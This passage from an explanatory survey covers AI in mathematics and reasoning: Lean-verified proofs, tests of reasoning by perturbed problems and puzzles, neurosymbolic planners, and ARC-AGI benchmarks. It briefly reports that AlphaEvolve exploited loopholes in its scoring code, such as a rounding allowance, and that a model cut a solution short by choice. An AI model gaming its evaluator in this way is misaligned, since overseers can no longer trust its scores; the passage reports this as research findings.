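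Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result at the time. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether their solutions always stay well behaved. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the solutions can break down. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives. The closest statement in the Lean code is a weaker bound that needs five, and the code proves it by a different calculation. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. The theorem is therefore better supported than the paper that people are trying to learn from.

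The most thorough check so far was of a different company's result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that apart from the negative even integers, every zero of a certain function has real part ½. It determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The October manuscripts included a claim that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had developed with the company's model Claude.

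In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They confirmed four things:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
- The code compiled without errors, and dozens of people reproduced this.
- Two independent tools found that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
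- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Most of the list concerns whether the code proves the intended theorem and whether the software can be trusted. Understanding the proof is a separate task, and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands it.

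Other claims have had less scrutiny. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it. In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version passed three independent checkers. OpenAI also published a proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25, and formalised the main claim in Lean. If that result holds up, a model that writes proofs has gone far beyond what AlphaEvolve achieved by editing programs.

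### Three places for a checker

AlphaProof and the Riemann proof both depended on Lean, but at different stages. A checker such as Lean can supply the training signal, guide the search for an answer, or certify a finished answer.

| System | In training | During the search | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Engine generated the examples | Engine derived each step | Nothing further needed |
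| AlphaProof | Lean accepted or rejected proofs | Lean checked each step | Nothing further needed |
| AlphaEvolve | No training of its own | Evaluator scored each program | Exact check of the formulas |
| OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model | Undisclosed | None | Human graders |
| OpenAI's 2026 mathematics model | Undisclosed | Not fully disclosed | Lean for some results, experts for the rest |

OpenAI's recent results fit the last column best. The Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours to develop and then 17 hours to formalise and verify. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) describes the same sequence in two October results, including a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain logic problems. The model produced a proof one day, and the Lean version followed the next.

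If Lean was used only at the end, the model found these proofs by neural means and the symbolic program only increased confidence in them, which would favour the scaling hypothesis. But exact checks during training may account for much of a model's ability. The results also do not prove that scaling alone was enough, because OpenAI could have found a new training method and kept it private.

### Why an exact, cheap check matters

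An unreliable model can be part of a fairly reliable system if an exact checker tests its output. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a thousand. If it makes 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 99.3%, and the checker will identify it.

If the checker also accepts 1% of invalid proofs, the 5,000 attempts would produce about five valid proofs and 50 invalid ones that pass, so about nine in ten accepted proofs would be wrong. Training on them would reward the model for errors the checker misses. The time each check takes matters just as much. If an expert needed a week per check, 5,000 checks would take about a century.

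In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that it readily exploited loopholes in their scoring code, such as an allowance for rounding errors. They had to tighten the code, which is usually possible in mathematics because the person writing it can say precisely what counts as a solution.

Language models are making exact checks available for more of mathematics. Formalisation once took experts years, but models are becoming able to check their own work routinely. Quanta Magazine describes how Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days in September 2026. By November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread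 over tens of thousands of pages.

### Fields without an exact check

Even in mathematics, Lean cannot check whether a result is new or interesting. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* (2025) explains, the model had found existing solutions that the list's maintainer had missed. In a milder case, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results from August 2026 drew on recent ideas without proper citation. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 of the October manuscripts in his own area, and only seven seemed relevant to him.

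The most encouraging evidence for extending the recipe comes from prose proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade written proofs, starting from proofs that human experts had scored. They used its grades to train a second model to write proofs, and added a check that penalised the grader for inventing faults. The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. Graded prose proofs can therefore also provide a training signal at this level. However, mathematicians nearly always agree in the end on whether a proof is valid. A learned grader for legal arguments or business plans would have to imitate experts who often disagree, and whose mistakes may not be discovered for years.

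Experiment is the final check in the natural sciences, but it can take months and the result may be ambiguous. Simulators are faster, but their answers are only as good as their assumptions. Marra and colleagues make a similar point about a "shield", a program that blocks any action a formal specification forbids. A shield may not help if the network mislabels its input, as with the car that mistook pedestrians for red lights.

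AI research itself is an important borderline case. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Yudkowsky's argument is plausible for tasks such as making code run faster, which a computer can test in seconds. But testing a new way to train a large model may take weeks and a great deal of computing power, and a higher benchmark score does not establish that the model is more generally capable.

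Forecasters badly underestimated how fast the recipe would work where answers can be checked exactly. Mowshowitz reports that shortly before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still about 2035, and that in July 2026 it had been in the 2040s. That is a good reason to expect surprises in other fields with easy, definite tests. For general AI, it remains unclear how much ordinary work belongs to such fields and how well learned graders can replace exact checks in the rest.

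## Controlled tests of reasoning in language models

A language model can answer a mathematics problem correctly by working through it, or because the problem closely resembles others in its training data. Researchers try to tell these apart by changing a problem while keeping its logic. They may swap the names and numbers, add an irrelevant detail, or lengthen the problem so that it takes more repetitions of the same step. A conventional program, which binds variables to values, would solve every version. If a model's accuracy drops, critics often conclude that it never learned the underlying rule, but whether that follows depends on the kind of change.

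### School problems with altered details

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school math word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Apple, turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers.

They also made some questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the answer to $24. A second clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces it to $18.

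In the last variant, the extra clause sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The researchers tested 25 models. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of them:

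| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers had little effect on the strongest models' scores, and o1-mini did slightly better. The original scores come from only 100 questions, so a score of 90% has a standard error of about three percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops in this column are not significant under the statistical test their critics prefer. Any real drop may have occurred because the model saw some of the original questions in training.

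The irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the clause, although some weaker models improved considerably. Subtracting the small kiwis could be a bad guess about what the examiner wanted, since pupils learn that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. But this doesn't explain every error. One question asked what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview applied last year's prices and answered $261.90.

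Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. But their table fits a more gradual difference in ability between models. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 67 percentage points and o1-preview's by 19. The score of o1-preview, one of the first models trained to write out long reasoning, also barely fell when problems required more steps. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors now work on research mathematics, so the scores are out of date. However, proving theorems does not directly test whether an irrelevant remark, such as one about small kiwis, still misleads a model.

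### The Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the N − 1 back on top of it:

moves(N) = 2 × moves(N − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1

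Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. Each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution but leaves the rule unchanged, so the puzzle is a convenient test of whether a model can keep following a procedure.

In June 2025, another team at Apple, with some of the same members, published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). This widely discussed study used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In checker jumping, red and blue pieces on a line must swap places. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

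The main comparison was between two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and their counterparts without written-out reasoning. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Most models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, the models without written-out reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and all the models failed beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

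Two further findings suggested that length alone did not explain the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt included a solution procedure. Shojaee and colleagues argued that carrying out a known procedure should be much easier than discovering one, and that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The argument is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi than for checker jumping, because the procedure supplied for checker jumping was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it still had to do a lot of searching.

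### Replies to the Apple study

Critics found that the original study had wrongly counted failures on unsolvable river-crossing puzzles against the models. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this and limited their revised analysis to fewer than six pairs. The models still mostly failed from three pairs on, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

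Another objection was that the models ran out of tokens. One move takes about 10 tokens, so a full list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. The revised study leaves out towers of more than 12 disks. But the final list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at that size.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the most widely shared reply, contains both objections. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of it. According to The Decoder, Alex Lawsen later said it was a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying he had intended "obvious satire" and realised too late that people took it for serious research.

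The main calculation in Lawsen's first version was wrong. It assumed that a model writes out the complete list of moves again at every step, so that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves and the limit falls at six or seven disks. That would have explained the collapse, but the models do not write this way. Correcting the assumption moved the limit to 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen's new version proposed instead that models stop early by choice. It supports this with a Twitter message showing a model that broke off a solution "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but not the many attempts that contained an illegal move long before the end.

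Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics, but the result is believable because the program is a standard exercise that will have appeared many times in the models' training data. Writing it shows that a model can produce the rule. The Apple study tested a different ability, applying the rule hundreds of times without an error.

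In a passage that The Decoder quotes, a more serious critic, Lawrence Chan, asked why anyone should judge the language model alone when products such as ChatGPT also give it a code interpreter. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration, when the teacher already knows the answer and is testing whether the student understands the method. Marcus argues in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the critics' point supports his own position, since code is symbolic and a model that needs it is a hybrid.

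### How small errors add up

The collapse is less mysterious than it looks, because the simulator counted a solution as a failure if it contained a single wrong move. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never goes back to correct a mistake. Then:

probability of a perfect solution = p^(2^N − 1)

| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
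|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it solves 36% of ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles and practically none with 15 disks. Its success rate drops suddenly because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even though its grasp of the rule is as good at 15 disks as at five. A person with the same accuracy would also fail at ten disks about two times in three, and nobody would conclude that she did not understand the puzzle.

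Shojaee and colleagues considered and rejected a version of this explanation, noting that the first error usually came early, at around move 100 of the 1,023 that ten disks require. Early errors are a good argument against output limits, but a constant error rate would produce them too. A model that gets 99% of moves right has an even chance of making its first mistake within 69 moves, however long the puzzle is.

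They also reran DeepSeek-R1 set to always pick the most probable token, which removes the randomness from its answers, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. Unlucky random choices are therefore not the main cause, but accumulating errors could be, since a model can make a mistake every hundred moves without any randomness.

The calculation does not explain some of their results. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, so its accuracy per move must vary with the size of the puzzle. In river crossing with three pairs, the model typically went wrong around the fourth crossing, before errors had much chance to build up. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while river crossing requires the player to look ahead for a safe combination of passengers. River crossing is therefore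 better evidence of a weakness in reasoning, although Shojaee and colleagues add that the models may simply have seen few examples of it. Depending on examples in this way is a real limitation, but more or better training might reduce it. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* makes a similar point about the past, that larger models seem to have overcome many of the limits that earlier papers described.

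### A million moves without an error

If accumulated errors cause the collapse, then catching each error as it happens should prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers combined three techniques:

- **Decomposition.** Each call to a language model handles a single move.
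- **Voting.** The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is ahead of the others by a fixed number of votes, k.
- **Discarding suspect answers.** The system throws out any response with signs that something has gone wrong.

The system completed the whole task without a mistake.

A rough calculation shows why voting is so effective. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and an answer wins when it leads by k votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes are for the same answer, the chance that the wrong answer wins is about ((1 − p)/p)^k. With p at 99% and a required lead of four votes, that is (1/99)^4, or roughly one in 96 million. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then about 99%, and each move takes slightly more than four votes on average. Without voting, a model with the same accuracy would rarely get past a few hundred moves.

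The calculation assumes that the votes fail independently. If a model makes the same mistake every time in a certain position, the mistake wins the vote. The method also needs a task that divides into small steps with one clearly right answer each, and the researchers supplied that division. Nobody knows how to divide a legal dispute or a research project into a million such steps.

The experiment is awkward for both sides of the scaling dispute. A language model can evidently take part in an exact procedure of almost any length, so the collapse in the Apple study did not prove that it was unable to make the moves. But the reliability came from ordinary software that divided the task and counted the votes, which makes the system a hybrid on a loose definition. According to the paper itself, current models tend to make errors that will almost surely cause them to fail on a long enough task.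 Working around this tendency took engineering and a lot of computing power, but no new idea as significant as the transformer.

### A robot with a symbolic planner

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tufts University, moved the puzzle from text to a simulated robot arm. It replaced the disks with three or four numbered blocks and the pegs with areas on a table. The study compared a hybrid with π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that takes camera images and a written command and outputs arm movements.

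Researchers trained two versions of π0. The end-to-end version received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to work out the moves from its training. The guided version was told each correct step in turn, such as picking up the blue block, so it did not have to plan. Both versions trained on 300 recordings, half of which were complete games with three blocks.

The hybrid trained on only 50 recordings of single stacking moves and never saw a complete game. It works in three stages:

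1. People label how the recorded moves link one arrangement of blocks to another. A solver uses these links to infer a set of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes.
2. A user specifies the starting arrangement and the goal, and a conventional planning program finds a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other.
3. A neural network locates the blocks in the camera images, and small trained networks move the arm.

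Nobody wrote the rules of the game for the hybrid, but the labelled links contained information about which moves are possible, and π0 did not get those links. The hybrid's designers had also divided the job in advance into planning, seeing and moving.

| | End-to-end π0 | Guided π0 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
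| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block game | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

Training the hybrid took 34 minutes and about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. Training either version of π0 for this task took more than a day and a half and around 80 times as much energy, not counting the much larger training it had already had. Both versions of π0 also used eight to ten times as much energy as the hybrid to play a three-block game.

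The three-block results give little support to Marcus's claim, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, that the study vindicates the Apple paper. The game takes seven moves. The end-to-end model succeeded at 87% of single moves, so it should finish about 0.87^7, or 38%, of its games, and it finished 34%. The hybrid succeeded at 99% of single moves, so it should finish about 93%, and it finished 95%. Most of the gap between the two systems therefore comes from how reliably each can pick up one block and put it down. Duggan and colleagues agree that π0 failed mainly because its movements were imprecise, and say that it rarely lost track of the order of the moves altogether.

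With four blocks, the same calculation predicts that the end-to-end model would win about 12% of its games, but it won none, so here it did fail to generalise. It had trained on three-block games, which begin by moving the top block to the right, and it kept making that move when the four-block game required a move to the middle.

The guided version had a correct plan but still moved the block to the wrong place, and it did worse than the network without a plan. A symbolic planner is useless if the network does not carry out its instructions. The hybrid's success therefore depends on its specialised control networks at least as much as on its planner.

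A language model could perhaps have done the planning. Duggan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the rules of the game and pictures of the start and the goal. Of its 50 plans, 84% were optimal and the rest were invalid. If GPT-5 had planned and the hybrid's controls had carried out the plans, the system might have won about 80% of three-block games (84% of the hybrid's 95%). The exact planner would still be better and use far less computing power, but the gap between 95% and 80% is much smaller than the one between 95% and 34%. Two much smaller models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, produced no valid plans, which suggests that planning of this kind improves with scale.

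*SkipVLA* (2026), a later study, better isolates the planner's effect. It reports real-robot tests of two newer models of the same type, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, with and without classical planning. Across three pick-and-place tasks, the models succeeded more often with the planner and used less energy per trial, by 29.1% for π0.5 and 52.4% for MolmoAct2. These savings are useful but much smaller than a tenfold reduction.

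*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system for simulated household tasks in which a vision-language model extracts the relevant facts and a symbolic planner searches for a plan. It succeeded in 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another. At every model size tested, it did much better than models that acted directly on what they saw or reasoned freely in words. A small model with the planner was also more reliable than a much larger model without one. This comes closer than the Tufts study to a test of Richard Sutton's claim that the advantage of built-in structure disappears with scale. The advantage did not disappear within the range tested. However, the models without a planner also had to keep track of the situation and work out what each action does, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search.

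Planning programs of this sort are decades old, but someone has to describe the possible actions to them for every new kind of task. Marcus concedes that the Tufts system is "purpose-built" and says he would like a general one that could work out for itself what each situation requires. A household robot would have to do this many times a day, in kitchens where nobody has described the possible actions in advance.

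## Puzzle benchmarks for unfamiliar problems

François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a system can work out a rule that nobody has described to it. He published the first version in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, released a second version in March 2025 and a third in March 2026. Symbolic programs, neural networks and hybrids have all attempted the same puzzles, so the scores allow a fairly direct comparison.

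### An ARC-AGI task

In the first two versions, a task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns every input into its output, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new input. In this small made-up task, numbers stand for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
1 . .      . . .     . 3 .      . . .     5 4 .
. . 2  ->  . . .     . 3 .  ->  . 3 .     . 4 .  ->  ?
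. . .      1 . 2     . . .      . 3 .     . . .
```

Coloured cells fall to the bottom of their column, so the answer has a 5 at the bottom left and two 4s at the bottom of the middle column. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and their rules are usually harder to spot.

Chollet wanted puzzles that neither stored knowledge nor hand-written rules could solve. Each task has its own rule, so a programmer cannot write it in advance, and two to six examples are too few for ordinary training. The rules use only ideas that almost everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on hidden tasks from the first version. ARC Prize limited the second version's test sets to tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts, according to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026). People can therefore solve every one of these tasks, although a typical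 person may not solve them all.

ARC-AGI-2 has three test sets of 120 tasks each, and a score means little without knowing which one it comes from:

- **Public.** Anyone can study these tasks, so designers may have adapted a solver to them.
- **Semi-private.** ARC Prize uses these to test commercial models, whose owners could in principle record them.
- **Private.** Nobody outside ARC Prize has had access to these tasks. They decide the final ranking in an annual contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions.

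### Searching for a program

Program synthesis means searching for a program that reproduces a set of examples. A researcher first writes a small language of operations that suit the puzzles, such as rotating a grid, recolouring a shape or letting cells fall. A search program then tries combinations of these operations and keeps any that turn every example input into its output. In the task above, "move everything down one row" works for the second example but not for the first, where the 1 falls two rows. "Let cells fall" works for both, so the search program applies it to the test input.

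The resulting program is exact and readable, but the search fails if the language lacks an operation that the rule needs. Adding operations makes the search longer. With 100 operations, there are 100 programs of one step, a million of three steps and 10 billion of five. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, used this kind of search and solved only about a fifth of the hidden tasks. ARC Prize later removed the tasks solved in that contest from the ARC-AGI-2 test sets because brute-force search could solve them.

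A neural network can narrow the search by suggesting promising operations. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a hybrid of this type that outperformed brute-force search by a factor of 235 but scored only 3.5% on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks.

### Language models as programmers

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, replaced the hand-made language with Python and the blind search with a language model. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, calls this the canonical example of the approach. Given the examples, GPT-4o wrote roughly 8,000 programs per puzzle. A computer ran each program on the examples, and the model revised the most promising failures using a description of their errors. Greenblatt then used the programs that fitted every example to answer the test. He reported solving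 about half of the public puzzles he tried.

Running a program on the examples is an exact check that takes little compute, like Lean's check of a proof, but it is weaker because a program may fit every example and still contain the wrong rule. In the task above, one program might drop each cell separately and another might slide each column down as a solid block. Both programs produce the same outputs on the two examples, but they would produce different outputs on a column with a gap in it.

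A network can also predict the output grid directly, without writing a program. When researchers trained one network to write programs and another to predict grids, using the same architecture and data, one failed most of the tasks that the other solved. Programs did better at exact calculation and at combining several steps, while direct prediction did better with visual patterns that are hard to put into words or code. A solver can easily combine the two by trying programs until one fits all the examples, then predicting the grid directly if none does within its budget. A team from MIT and Cornell that combined both approaches scored 47.5% on 100 semi-private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

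This is good evidence that the two methods had different strengths in the small networks of 2024, but a single larger network might still acquire both sets of strengths.

### Training on the test puzzle

Another approach, a limited form of continual learning, adjusts a network's weights for each puzzle before it answers. If a task has three examples, the system can hide each one's output in turn and practise predicting it from the other two, which gives three practice tasks. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions of each task, or 24 in all, and swapping colours gives many more. After training on these, the network answers the real test, and the system normally discards the weight changes.

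NVARC, a team from the chip-maker NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with a system of this type built around a model with 4 billion parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per task, the best result among 1,455 teams. Much smaller networks also did well for their size. ARC Prize gave its third paper award that year to a system that trains a tiny network from scratch on each puzzle alone and solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks.

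Generating programs did not clearly help at this scale. Trelis and Lewis Hemens spent about three months having models write Python for ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two tasks out of 120. They then switched to a small recursive network, which repeatedly revises its answer, and scored 6.67%.

### Loops that propose, test and refine

Program-writing works better when the model gets more feedback from each failure. In a refinement loop, the model proposes a few programs, a computer scores their outputs on the examples, and the best programs go back into the prompt with their errors. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves algorithms in much the same way. The refinement loop Jeremy Berman describes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, when language models on their own scored at most 18%.

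Berman later replaced the Python programs with instructions in plain English. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* reports 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task. English can express a rule such as "complete the pattern" that is awkward to write as code. But only a language model can carry out such an instruction, and it may make mistakes that Python would not. The loop could still compare the resulting grids exactly with the example outputs. Berman's result suggests that testing and revising mattered more than a formal language.

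The gains over a model working alone were large but short-lived. Poetiq, a start-up, built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, at about $30 per task. Later the same month, December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9% without Poetiq's loop, according to a table by IntuitionLabs. In February 2026 two companies published their own figures for the public set:

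- Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that letting models write and run code added 10 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 20 for Claude Opus 4.5.
- Imbue (2026) reports that an evolutionary loop multiplied the score of Kimi K2.5 by 2.8 and that of Gemini 3 Flash by 1.8. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it reached 95%.

By September, GPT-6 had scored 95.0% on non-public tasks without such a loop. This resembles the pattern in Sutton's bitter lesson. But the loops may also have influenced the models. A reasoning model can propose a rule, test it against the examples and revise it in its written reasoning, and its developers may have trained it to do so.

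### Scores and costs

The table lists the main results on all three versions. Most of the 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Costs are per task for the first two versions and for the whole test for ARC-AGI-3.

| Date | System | Test set | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1** | | | | |
| Dec 2024 | Berman's Python loop | Semi-private | 53.6% | not given |
| Dec 2024 | OpenAI o3-preview | Semi-private | 75.7% | $200 |
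| 2025 | Berman's English loop | Semi-private | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Semi-private | 98.5% | not given |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | | |
| Nov 2025 | NVARC | Private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Dec 2025 | Poetiq's loop | Semi-private | 54% | $30 |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Semi-private | 92.5% | not given |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8% | not given |
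| **ARC-AGI-3** | | | | |
| Mar 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Semi-private | 0.37% | not given |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard harness | Semi-private | 7.8% | not given |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | not given |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The biggest jump on ARC-AGI-1 came with o3-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length. Less than two months earlier, Knoop and Chollet (2024) had written in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough to beat the contest. Whether o3 proved them wrong depends on what counts as deep learning. ARC Prize (2025), which Knoop and Chollet founded, considers such reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs" (large language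 models). On that view, beating the first version took a new idea, because years of enlarging models without it had produced a score of only 18%. Improved models of the same general type then beat the second version, which fits the scaling hypothesis better, although the companies have not published everything they changed.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Completing a level is not enough for full marks. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level at the launch was:

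level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many actions as that player gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. People completed all the games, but few would score 100% by this formula. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

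Early models identified details but failed to combine them. ARC Prize examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Opus discovered by its sixth step that one control rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to rotate the container before pouring to reproduce a target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade classic Breakout and wasted its moves following the wrong rules.

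Hand-written help did not carry over between games. A harness is the ordinary software that connects a model to its task and manages its memory. With a harness that people had built for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. MYCIN's hand-written rules also did not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

### The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter

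GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September 2026 came from the same model on the same games. Under the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI found in July that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn from a list of moves and brief notes, without the plans behind them.

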